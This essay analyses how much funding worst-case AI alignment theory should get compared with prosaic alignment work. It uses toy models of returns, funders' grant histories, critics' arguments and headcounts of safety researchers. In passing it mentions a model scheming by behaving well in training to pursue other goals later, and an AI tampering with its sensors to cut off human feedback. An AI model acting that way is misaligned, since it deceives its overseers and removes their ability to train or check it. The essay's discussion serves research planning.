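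Other funders complicate this because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, an extra dollar mostly brings the solution forward if other people will keep paying for the research anyway. When the field spends $20 million a year, an extra $20 million brings the date forward by a year. Getting a malaria vaccine a year earlier saves the people who would have died in that year. The value of getting an alignment theory result a year earlier depends mainly on whether that moves it from just after the deadline to just before it.

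The formula ignores when money is spent and treats every dollar as equally useful. But $100 million over ten years would probably produce more theory than $100 million in the six months after prosaic methods fail. The formula also leaves out adoption. If a successful theory has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time and a 60 percent chance of adoption after that, $100 million removes 2 points rather than 6.7. Christiano's figure for ARC's next few years is lower still, at about 0.4 points. The 6.7 figure is best read as the effect of $100 million if everything after the discovery went well.

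### Which assumption matters most

The lower limit, a, matters much more than the upper limit, b. If b is $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the problem could be ten times harder, but $100 million still removes 5 points. If a is $1 million, a budget of $5 million removes 3.5 points and a budget of $100 million removes 10. If a is $100 million, a budget of $100 million removes nothing.

The view that small theory budgets are worthless can be understood as a claim about the lower limit. Suppose any total below $500 million is wasted and the rest of the illustration stays the same.

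| Total spent on theory | Points of risk removed if a = $10 million | Points of risk removed if a = $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| $20 million | 2.0 | 0 |
| $100 million | 6.7 | 0 |
| $500 million | 11.3 | 0 |
| $1 billion | 13.3 | 4.6 |
| $10 billion | 20 | 20 |

Both columns assume that a threshold exists and differ only in how low it might be. With a lower limit of $10 million, a funder can start small and expect the best returns early. With a lower limit of $500 million, the best value comes at about $1.36 billion, where each point of risk reduction costs roughly $200 million. A funder who believes in the higher limit and cannot bring the field's total funding well above it should spend the money on something else.

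The lower limit could plausibly be high. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable task of difficulty 1,000. The project's total difficulty is at least 1,000, however easy the unknown task turns out to be. Alignment theory might be like this if turning a finished theory into a training method for the largest models takes a lot of engineering and computing. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* makes a similar point about the Covid vaccine. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people.

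These examples are persuasive because people knew what the expensive part was, which is mostly not the case for alignment theory. Somebody else may also pay for the expensive part. An AI company that wanted to use a promising training method would presumably pay for the computing itself, so the theory budget would have to cover only the development of the ideas. That work could also become cheaper if AI systems take over much of the mathematics, and a budget that is too small today might then be enough.

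A funder who is unsure about the lower limit can weight the columns by probability. If the funder puts 10 percent on the $10 million limit and 90 percent on the $500 million limit, spending $20 million removes 0.2 points on average, at $100 million a point. Spending $1.36 billion removes about 7.4 points on average, at about $183 million a point. The small budget remains better value until the funder is about 95 percent sure of the higher limit.

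However, the small budget leaves 19.8 of the 20 points in place. A budget can be very good value for money and still provide almost no cover. A funder could reasonably defend such a grant as a cheap bet, but calling it insurance would suggest that it removes a substantial part of the hard-world risk, and on these numbers it removes only 1 percent.

### What small budgets buy below the threshold

The strict threshold also depends on the assumption that research which falls short of a full solution is worthless. Cotton-Barratt has a second model, for a field with many separate problems, in which even a small budget is enough to solve some of them. In one example, researchers face 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and work on all of them at once because they can't tell which are easy. After 200 units of effort they have solved 16 problems, which is more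 than a quarter of the 58 they have solved after 1,000 units.

Under these conditions, the field's actual returns, as well as its expected returns, are roughly logarithmic. But the conditions may not hold for worst-case theory. They require that no single discovery be worth much more than all the others, and Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt also notes that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, so that solving the others helps little. For example, solving every part of the shutdown problem except how to make a capable agent care about the answer may not make the world much safer.

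Partial results are most valuable when they help with something other than the full solution. For example, an estimate of how often a network fails could improve ordinary training even if it could not rule out deliberate deception. But part of that benefit comes if alignment turns out to be easy, and that part does not count as insurance. Someone who justifies a theory grant by its usefulness to prosaic alignment work is therefore no longer treating it as a hedge.

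Negative results fit the insurance argument better. A proof that a whole class of methods must fail saves later researchers from trying them, and it could show developers that they shouldn't rely on such a method. Lack of success is informative too. Suppose the field has spent $100 million in the first illustration without solving the problem. A solution must then take more than $100 million, and doubling the total to $200 million has a 15 percent chance of success, up from the 10 percent that any doubling had at the start. If the funder began with a 50 percent chance that the problem had a solution in the range, failure also lowers that chance to 40 percent. The next doubling then has a 6 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent at the start.

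A run of failures shows that a small budget was a mistake only if the funder had reason to expect signs of progress and saw none. Cotton-Barratt's calculation also requires people to recognise a solution when they have one. This is harder in alignment theory than in most of mathematics, because a correct proof can still rest on a definition of safety that leaves out the danger.

The best argument for spending below the threshold may be that it keeps expertise alive. In a crisis, governments and companies might offer $1 billion for an alternative to prosaic methods, but a field with no researchers could not spend it quickly. Another comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* describes this difficulty in work on adapting to extreme heat, where the commenter concluded that donors had nowhere to put their money because no organisations were doing the work. If there is a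 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, and a small annual budget kept enough theorists at work to raise a later emergency programme's chance of success by 5 percentage points, that budget would remove 1 percentage point of risk.

That single point depends on somebody providing the later billion, the warning coming early enough, and the theorists knowing things that capable newcomers could not learn in a few months. Paying to keep a small group of specialists available is also different from funding a research programme. A funder who wants to keep such a group available should judge it by whether it could train others and expand, rather than by how many papers it publishes in the meantime.

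These benefits make it unlikely that all spending below $500 million is wasted, but they don't show that small budgets provide much protection. The results of past theory funding are evidence about which curve is more accurate, but the answer also depends on how a funder splits money between theory and everything else.

### How to split a budget

Logarithmic returns lead to a simple rule for dividing money between approaches. Let q again be the chance of a hard world, but let t now be how much doubling the spending on theory, rather than adding a fixed sum, raises the chance of success in a hard world. Likewise, let e be how much doubling the spending on prosaic work raises the chance of success in a world that isn't hard. The weight of theory is then w = q × t, and the weight of prosaic work is v = (1 − q) × e.

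If a funder spends x on theory and y on prosaic work, the reduction in risk grows with w ln x + v ln y. An extra dollar for theory adds an amount proportional to w/x, and an extra dollar for prosaic work adds an amount proportional to v/y. If one of these is larger, the funder can do better by moving a dollar towards it. The best split is therefore the one where w/x = v/y, and since x and y add up to the whole budget, theory's share is

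w / (w + v).

The same argument works for any number of approaches, and each one's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Cotton-Barratt conjectures a similar rule for a field in which people know the benefit of solving each problem but not how hard it is. They should work on all the problems at once and divide resources in proportion to the benefits.

If a doubling does equal good in both worlds, theory's share is the chance of the hard world. Otherwise the two can be very different. The table below gives theory's share when that chance is 20 percent.

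| | Doubling prosaic work adds 10 points in the easy world | Adds 5 points | Adds 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling theory adds 10 points in the hard world | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| Doubling theory adds 2 points in the hard world | 5% | 9% | 20% |

The rule also works backwards, from a share to the beliefs that would justify it. Suppose worst-case theory gets 4 percent of the money, as in the central estimate for Coefficient Giving, and prosaic work gets the rest. With a 20 percent chance of a hard world, that split is right if doubling prosaic work would help in the easy world six times as much as doubling theory would help in the hard one. Someone could believe this, particularly if theorists have no promising plan. Proposing a higher target share amounts to claiming that the ratio is smaller.

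The right-hand column of the table shows how much theory's share depends on the AI companies. If they would solve alignment in the easy world without help, additional prosaic work changes little there, so e is small and theory's share rises. In that case, a funder might give theory more than half of the budget while still thinking the hard world unlikely.

Company spending on prosaic work raises the share of a funder's budget that should go to theory, even if e stays the same. Suppose the weights imply that 20 percent of all spending should go to theory, a funder has $500 million, and companies will spend another $500 million on equally useful prosaic work whatever the funder does. The total is $1 billion, so theory should get $200 million, which is 40 percent of the funder's budget. If the companies spend $2 billion instead, theory should get $500 million, which is the funder's entire budget.

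This argument's weak point is its assumption that the companies' money is equally useful. Companies have less commercial reason to look for rare failures that would delay a release than to make models follow instructions. Christiano concedes that existing methods may fail for lack of effort, which is a reason to think e is still large for some kinds of prosaic work. If a funder paid only for those kinds, which the companies neglect, the case for moving the money to theory would be much weaker.

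The rule also assumes that each approach helps only in its own world. If prosaic work produces AI systems that are safe enough to use for theory research, it also helps in the hard world, which lowers theory's share. Theory's share rises if theory also improves ordinary training.

Finally, the rule ignores any minimum amount that theory needs before it becomes useful. Suppose the weights again give theory 20 percent, but theory is worthless until its total passes $10 million. Out of a total alignment budget of $100 million, theory would get $20 million. That is above the minimum, but the money would still do more good in prosaic work, because half of it would go on reaching the minimum. Theory becomes worth funding only when the total budget reaches about $122 million, and its best share then jumps from zero to 20 percent. If the minimum is $500 million, with the same weights, the jump comes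 at a total of about $6.1 billion, of which theory would get $1.2 billion. Manifund's main funders expected to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, so even if all of it went to alignment research, they would need more than three years at that rate to reach that total.

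## Why do critics call small theory budgets a token hedge?

No prominent critic seems to have made the whole charge in one place. The authors who come closest have a broader complaint, that AI safety as a field avoids its hardest problems. Most of them expect the hard world, so they think of work on those problems as the main plan rather than as a hedge. Taken together, though, their complaints contain four separate claims about small theory budgets:

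- The sums are below critical mass.
- The grants are too short or unstable for slow work.
- Money labelled as theory often pays for work that would not help in a hard world.
- Small grants let funders feel protected, or look it, when they are not.

Doubling every grant might fix the first problem without affecting the third, and a funder can be honest about a grant that is far too small.

### Too little money, or too few people

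The best-documented small theory grant went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that developed the agent foundations agenda. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year, and its director said it could stop looking for extra money at $3–4 million. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, but it doubted the research and gave $500,000 instead. It had asked advisers and outside academics to review five of MIRI's results, and concluded that together they were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

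Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, said in 2017 that it seemed worth supporting enough of this research to gather evidence on whether it would apply to advanced AI, let other researchers come across it, and make it reasonably likely that the funder would find out if the work was more important than it looked. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. But a budget that meets those goals can still be far too small to finish the research.

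Dewey also estimated that if the agenda reached a high level of maturity and researchers did little other alignment work, it would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Dewey lowered this to 10 percent because other approaches might make the agenda unnecessary. In a hard world those approaches fail, so 20 percent is the more relevant figure for a hedge. Both figures assume that the agenda matures. If $2 million a year gave it, say, a one in ten chance of maturing, the grant would have removed at most about 2 percent of the hard-world risk. That is very little protection, but Open Philanthropy doubted the work and did not claim that the grant was more than a cheap bet.

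John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field lacks people with the skill to work on its hardest problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth blames its reliance on university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In Wentworth's view, these recruits look at the hardest problems and see nowhere to start. Wentworth thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and wants people at that level to form a community mostly separate from the present field. A later reviewer of the post objected that it was wrong about the technical background of researchers at MATS. If Wentworth is right, larger theory budgets would achieve little unless they reached different people.

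None of these critics says how many people or how much money would be enough, so their claim is hard to test against any particular budget.

Some critics make tiny grants themselves. A donor who writes as plex thinks that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at anything like the current level of alignment theory. Yet in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026), plex expects to make mostly grants of less than $50,000, to individuals and very small organisations. This is partly because plex has limited money to give, but plex also likes cheap projects by people who have already built something useful. Evidently plex doesn't think each grant has to reach critical mass by itself.

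Each funder also doesn't have to cover the whole risk. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that many small donors with different views can together hedge against the dominant strategy being wrong. They can only do this if they judge projects independently, which can lead them to fund bad projects. plex largely ignores the worry that projects rejected by bigger funders may be bad. A commenter replied that a donor who never defers to others will, on average, pick projects that turn out worse than expected, because some are neglected for good reason.

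Pooling money also helps most when it goes to the same problem. OpenAI's $7.5 million made up about a fifth of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, which typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. If the first 60 grantees chosen by UK AISI shared the entire fund, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. Spreading money this way makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work and a modest grant is enough to find out. But if every approach needs a large amount of money before it produces results, all 60 projects could be underfunded.

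### Grants too short for slow work

Wentworth imagines two new researchers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to solve eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether he has made a catastrophe less likely. Over time, the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but this process would favour them even if they were not.

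Short grants strengthen this selection because they give slow work less time to produce anything visible. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another agreed, but asked how funders can decide whom to pay if good work produces nothing visible for years.

Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, similarly complained in 2026 that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research, such as deep learning theory and agent foundations. Proposals in these areas often have no short-term milestones and come from people without an established record, so funders struggle to assess them. Braun thought this was probably true of any research field and did not claim that grantmakers could easily fix it.

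Shlegeris, who thinks the AI safety community is already too enthusiastic about novel ambitious research, agreed with Braun about jobs but not about funding. Nadeau also replied to Braun's point about funding, counting $40 million in mathematical grants. The bias in jobs may be harder to remove. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes, who already had funding for ambitious work on brain-like AI, could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious work at an AI company.

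Another participant in that discussion, who had seen a lot of grantmaking, guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious proposals. Many of them have strong opinions and their own favourite research directions. Longer grants would require fewer of these judgements, but each mistake would cost more.

MIRI's history partly supports the complaint that funding is unstable. In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research. The case improved within about a year. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. That is $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million it had previously turned down.

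Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the larger grant. It had made other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had also written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical but now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would be extremely valuable. A programme whose funding can more than double largely because of one review is not very secure, even though three years is a reasonable length for a grant and Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $7.7 million.

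Short grants can also lead to long ones. As *When you donate can matter more than where* recounts, Timaeus began as a six-month project. It received $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year. Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025, and in June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution. But Timaeus studies existing neural networks, so it could show funders results along the way. Much agent foundations work produces nothing comparable in six months.

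### Theory that would not help in a hard world

Proofs about debate count as theory, yet Wentworth uses debate as the example of an easy problem. A grant labeled "theory" is therefore not necessarily a hedge.

Wentworth believes that researchers often turn away from hard problems before funders have any influence. In another example, Carol studies eliciting latent knowledge and realises that an AI could tamper with its sensors, much as in Christiano's story about the cameras. That would remove the feedback people need to train the system or test a solution. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this by adding a simplifying assumption, or by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest.

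This would be a particularly bad habit in people who are supposed to provide a hedge. If Carol assumes the sensors are accurate, her method may fail in the situation the funder feared.

plex's list of exclusions shows how much money this argument could disqualify. It covers most work on evaluations, interpretability and AI control, and also "Science of ML" theory that has no clear path to helping a lot with the alignment of superintelligence. plex fears that such theory will speed up AI development more than it helps alignment. The list of work that plex would fund includes Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical agenda, Wentworth's research, and some but not all of the work at Resolution. A funder who agreed would probably exclude much of learning theory. The central estimate for worst-case theory, 4 percent of Coefficient Giving's commitments, would then fall towards the 1 percent for agent foundations.

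But neither author proves that the excluded work is useless. Wentworth mostly takes this for granted and links to arguments elsewhere. The post explains how a field could drift towards easy problems, but it doesn't show that the results would fail in a hard world. One reviewer thought much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. An organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth holds up as a good example, also objected to the blanket dismissal and called research on debate vitally important.

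The comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* include a comparison with the history of neural networks, which older researchers in language and vision used to dismiss as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence. Some of the papers that turned out to matter most, including early work on how performance improves with scale, attracted little attention at first. Progress on a hard problem may not look like a direct attack on it. Wentworth partly accepted this, and said that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have, but still thought that most prosaic work would stop being relevant once other parts of the problem changed.

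The theory that these critics prefer faces the same objection. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's technical advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Dewey had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. MIRI's director replied that basic theory from people such as Shannon, Turing and Bayes had been useful in this way, by giving researchers the right tools and a means of judging progress.

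Today's most capable systems use deep learning, so the advisers' scenario looks much more likely than it did then. The two sides agree that some theory would be useless in a hard world, but disagree about which theory. A funder who can't tell who is right has a reason to pay for both kinds, but only part of that money will be a hedge.

### Do small grants make funders feel safe?

The claim about false reassurance is the most damaging of the four because, if true, it would make a small theory budget worse than none, but it also has the least direct evidence. Wentworth describes the chief of an imaginary AI company who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy, perhaps as a "political fig leaf". The chief hears two experts and endorses the one whose views are easier to reconcile with racing. This example is a criticism of how companies choose their beliefs about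 safety and doesn't mention theory grants.

OpenAI has come closest to describing its theory funding as a hedge. Its 2026 announcement says that fundamental breakthroughs might change the alignment problem, and that "uncorrelated work" outside the companies would then be especially important. Investors also use "uncorrelated" for assets that don't all lose value together. The grant may have been good publicity too, because OpenAI says it helped make the Alignment Project one of the largest dedicated funds for independent alignment research. But the announcement calls for "all hands on deck" and does not present the grant as a reason to worry less or to build AI faster.

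The UK AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project fund is needed because present methods for training and controlling AI are likely to be insufficient for future systems. If so, the fund is meeting an expected need, and calling it insurance against a remote possibility would be misleading.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI in 2016 were more mixed, and included uncertainty about its own assessment and the value of having people in the field who think differently. But some of the money was a token of acknowledgement, given partly for MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment and partly to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on Open Philanthropy's review of their work. However, Open Philanthropy published that review even though it was unflattering, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted the grant to make it look protected.

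No funder seems to have said publicly that its theory grants let it worry less. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because a funder that felt this way might not notice and would have little reason to announce it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, accused Open Philanthropy in 2024 of caring too much about appearances. He said it avoided people who might say strange or controversial things or strain its main donor's relationships. As a result, he said, MIRI and many of the field's founders could no longer get its money for the work they thought most important. Another commenter mostly agreed, especially about policy grants. A third suggested a more ordinary explanation, that Open Philanthropy had only two technical safety grantmakers and didn't fund much technical work of any kind. Habryka agreed that technical grants had been limited but pointed to its large spending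 on policy and training.

Habryka also qualified the list, noting for example that ARC had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, answering critics in general, said that most outside guesses about its rejections were wrong and that it often left good projects to more suitable funders. Habryka was unconvinced, because other funders supplied so little of the money. One of his more tentative guesses was that Redwood Research could not get a grant if it reapplied, but Coefficient Giving has since approved more than $70 million for it.

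Even if Habryka was right about 2024, his accusation doesn't fit the idea that theory grants serve as cover. A funder that sees theorists as a risk to its reputation will want to stop paying them, because even a small grant would associate it with them. Habryka's account is better evidence that theory funding was unstable.

### Evidence on token action

Psychologists have studied whether a small good deed makes people do less afterwards, an effect they call moral licensing. The first meta-analysis, which pooled many experiments, found an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and later corrections for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.18 or slightly below zero, depending on the method.

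Replications have also gone badly. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of a 2001 experiment. Participants first chose the best of five job applicants. In some groups the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man, so choosing that person gave participants some proof that they were not prejudiced. All participants then said whether another job would suit one gender or ethnicity better. In the original study, people with this proof expressed stronger preferences for men or for White candidates. Among 932 people in the replication, the effect was close to zero for ethnicity and was reversed for gender.

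Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the failed replications. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and, after correcting for publication bias, found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people could see what participants did and no effect when nobody could. Many of the failed replications took place online, where nobody was watching. If this is right, people do less after a good deed because they have secured a good reputation, not because they feel better about themselves.

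Grants are usually public, so that result suggests a funder might well relax once it has impressed other people, but there is little support for the idea that a small grant eases its conscience. Even the first claim extrapolates a long way from the experiments, which tested individuals, usually over a short period, whereas foundations have staff who review their grants for years. The difference between observed and unobserved experiments is also only a correlation, since the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

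Research on environmental behaviour bears more directly on whether small steps replace large ones. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens after people are encouraged to adopt one green behaviour. Their intentions to adopt another rose slightly, by 0.17 standard deviations, but their actual behaviour fell by 0.03 and their support for environmental policies by 0.01, both negligible amounts.

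The "single action bias", a term from the psychologist Elke Weber, fits the charge best. According to Financial Advisor's *Climate Change Measures Are a Lot More Popular Than Americans Think*, it came from surveys of farmers about climate change. Some wanted a government policy, some would change how they farmed, and others would adapt their finances, but none thought they might need several responses. Weber concluded that people facing a threat take one step to relieve their anxiety, even if it isn't very effective, and then stop looking for others. The surveys are suggestive, but they don't show that the farmers would have done more without their first option.

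The funders' behaviour is probably better evidence than any of these studies. If small theory grants made them complacent, they should have lost interest after the first few. Open Philanthropy instead followed its $500,000 for MIRI with $3.75 million and later $7.7 million. Under its new name, it followed the $40 million that Nadeau counted with Resolution's $160 million, and theory's share of its commitments probably rose as well. Funding was scarce in some of the years between, and by 2024 Habryka listed MIRI among the organisations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. But a shortage of grantmakers and changes in the main donor's preferences explain those years at least as well as complacency does.

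## Does theory take people who would do more good elsewhere?

Theory grants take researchers' time as well as money. Some people in the field think the time matters more, which gives them a reason to think even a small theory budget is too big.

The argument is that good alignment researchers are scarcer than money. A donor can give more money within months, but a good researcher takes years to train, and a few of the best may account for much of the field's progress. Theory attracts some of these people because its problems are deep and suit mathematical talent. If alignment turns out to be easy, which the funder thinks more likely, their theorems will probably change little. The same people could have improved the training methods that developers will actually use, or found faults in models before release. When a funder pays a theorist a salary of $200,000, the field also loses whatever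 that person would have achieved on the main plan, which may be worth far more than the salary.

Paul Christiano's career shows why the worry is reasonable. He helped develop RLHF at OpenAI before founding ARC to work on theory, and few people were better placed to improve prosaic methods. Christiano grants that existing methods might fail for lack of effort. If they do, every strong researcher who left prosaic work will have made that failure slightly more likely.

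### Who makes the argument

Published optimists about prosaic alignment mostly argue that the world is easy, not that theorists should work on something else. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, for example, contends that the usual arguments about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, give almost no evidence that ordinary pretraining followed by RLHF will eventually become unsafe. Anyone who accepts this should lower q, the probability of the hard world, which makes theory less valuable. But the essay offers no positive argument that alignment is easy, and it sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Companies do train such systems, so a reader could accept the whole essay and still think a hard world fairly likely.

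Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research comes closest to making the full objection. In May 2026 Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised people who had pursued ambitious safety research that had not paid off, or had not paid off yet. Shlegeris replied that ARC's work was an example and had been worth trying, given what people knew beforehand. But he could not think of any ambitious research direction that the safety community should encourage more strongly. When Braun suggested several, including deep learning theory and agent foundations, Shlegeris was not excited about encouraging more people to do either, though he appreciated that people had tried agent foundations.

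This is a judgement about particular research programmes, and Shlegeris gave little reason for it. It is also about the value of adding another theorist rather than the value of the existing ones. Someone can be glad that ten people tried an idea and see no reason for an eleventh to try it, especially if the first ten found most of what there was to learn.

Shlegeris made an explicit opportunity-cost argument about mechanistic interpretability, not theory. Shlegeris thought interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead. Braun disagreed, and listed some interpretability work among the ambitious research with high expected value. Shlegeris also wished that interpretability researchers had either claimed progress more carefully or sooner adopted the pragmatic attitude that Google DeepMind's team set out in *A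 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). That team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and was measuring its progress by experiment.

Interpretability is probably more likely than theory to have taken talent from the main plan. Though mostly empirical, it has also served as a hedge, since Anthropic once called it the best bet if current techniques fall short. It has drawn in many more people than agent foundations ever did. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes some language researchers' frustration at the influx of eager trainees, and quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joke that the subject offers advisers, grants and free pizza.

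The claim that people are scarcer than money has some support, though the shortage depends on the kind of person. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* warns that available funding is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. MATS was advertising a training track for founders at the time, and the shortage it described was of "general managers" to take charge of promising ideas. Having a mathematician work alone on corrigibility may not worsen that shortage much. Beginners are not scarce. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

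Experienced researchers with good judgement are much harder to find. When one participant in Braun's discussion tried to think of people to assess ambitious proposals, they came up with the same 10 to 20 people who ought to be "doing everything". If theory employs several of those people, the objection is serious even though the field has plenty of applicants. But another participant thought that people with ambitious research programmes tend to have less experience. In that case, theory may attract many clever people but few who are already good at running research.

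### How many theorists there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the best published headcount. It lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the full-time equivalents at each. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 researchers and other technical staff. Adding up the staff in each of McAleese's categories gives the following totals.

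| Category | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical AI safety research | 4 | 1% |
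| Seven smaller categories | 26 | 4% |

Agent foundations has eight people (five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal), and theoretical research has four, all at ARC. Together they make up 2 percent of the total. Timaeus has another eight, whom McAleese places under interpretability. Including them raises the share to 3.3 percent, not far from the earlier estimate that worst-case theory gets 4 percent of Coefficient Giving's money.

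The count misses people. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their size from their websites. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that the result measures employment at safety organisations.

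Each organisation is also counted under only one category, so all 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute appear under evaluations, although the institute has its own agenda in learning theory. The number of theorists could easily be two or three times the 12 counted. Even 36 would be only 6 percent of 604, and correcting the other categories would probably lower that share.

Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount by subfield, but fellowships give some idea of where new researchers are going. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) gathers projects and mentors' streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tags each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth training people to do.

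A tally like this follows the supply of mentors more closely than the number of researchers. It counts a mentor who offers three small projects three times and omits theorists who take no trainees. Projects can also belong to several themes. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and gave one, on detecting deception inside a model, the tags alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The talent objection also depends on what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, which a count of themes can't measure.

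### Are theorists and empirical researchers the same people?

Employing theorists takes people away from prosaic work only if they could and would otherwise do it, and several well-known careers suggest that they can. Jacob Hilton studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and later ran ARC. Shlegeris moved the other way, working on research and outreach at MIRI before joining Redwood, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. METR, which tests the abilities of frontier models, began as a project within ARC. McAleese counted 31 people at METR, nearly eight times as many as at ARC. If Christiano's move to theory counts as a loss to prosaic work, METR should count as a gain.

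Younger researchers also move from theory into other work. Lily Li has a doctorate in theoretical computer science but spent a 2025 fellowship on changing how a model represents its own behaviour internally, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes a fellow who moved into the mathematical foundations of interpretability and might not have done so without the programme. That year's projects also engaged more with present-day machine learning than the 2023 projects did.

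But people who could do prosaic work might not choose it. Higher pay already draws people strongly to the companies, and those who stay in theory despite this often believe that prosaic methods will fail. Without a theory grant, some would leave technical research altogether. McAleese's list shows MIRI's technical work, with 10 researchers, ending in 2024, and a separate list of non-technical organisations shows MIRI starting again that year with five people in advocacy. Individual researchers may have gone to AI companies, but MIRI itself did not turn to prosaic alignment when it gave up on its theory programme.

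How theory groups hire also affects how many people they take from other safety work. Alex Altair told Transformer that when Dovetail was choosing a new team, considering people Altair already knew was much easier than vetting strangers from the internet. That is understandable in a group of five, but it means recruits will tend to come from the existing safety community, and these people are more likely to do other safety work if they aren't hired. A group that hired from mathematics departments would take fewer people from prosaic research.

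The UK Alignment Project is the largest recent attempt to recruit widely. More than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60 grantees. McAleese found only 67 active technical safety organisations in the world, so most of the 466 institutions must be outside the field as McAleese defined it.

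It is less clear how much of this money is for theory, because the institute has not divided it between theoretical and empirical work. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the institute's research priorities, ordered from most theoretical to most empirical. The list begins with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Interpretability, benchmarks and post-training come later. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the institute chose these areas partly because it thinks the safety community underrates them, and one outside reader called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*. However, the list doesn't show where the money went.

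The three projects that the institute describes in detail are a mixture:

- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They want to know, among other things, whether designers can shape a system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the result of training easier to predict.
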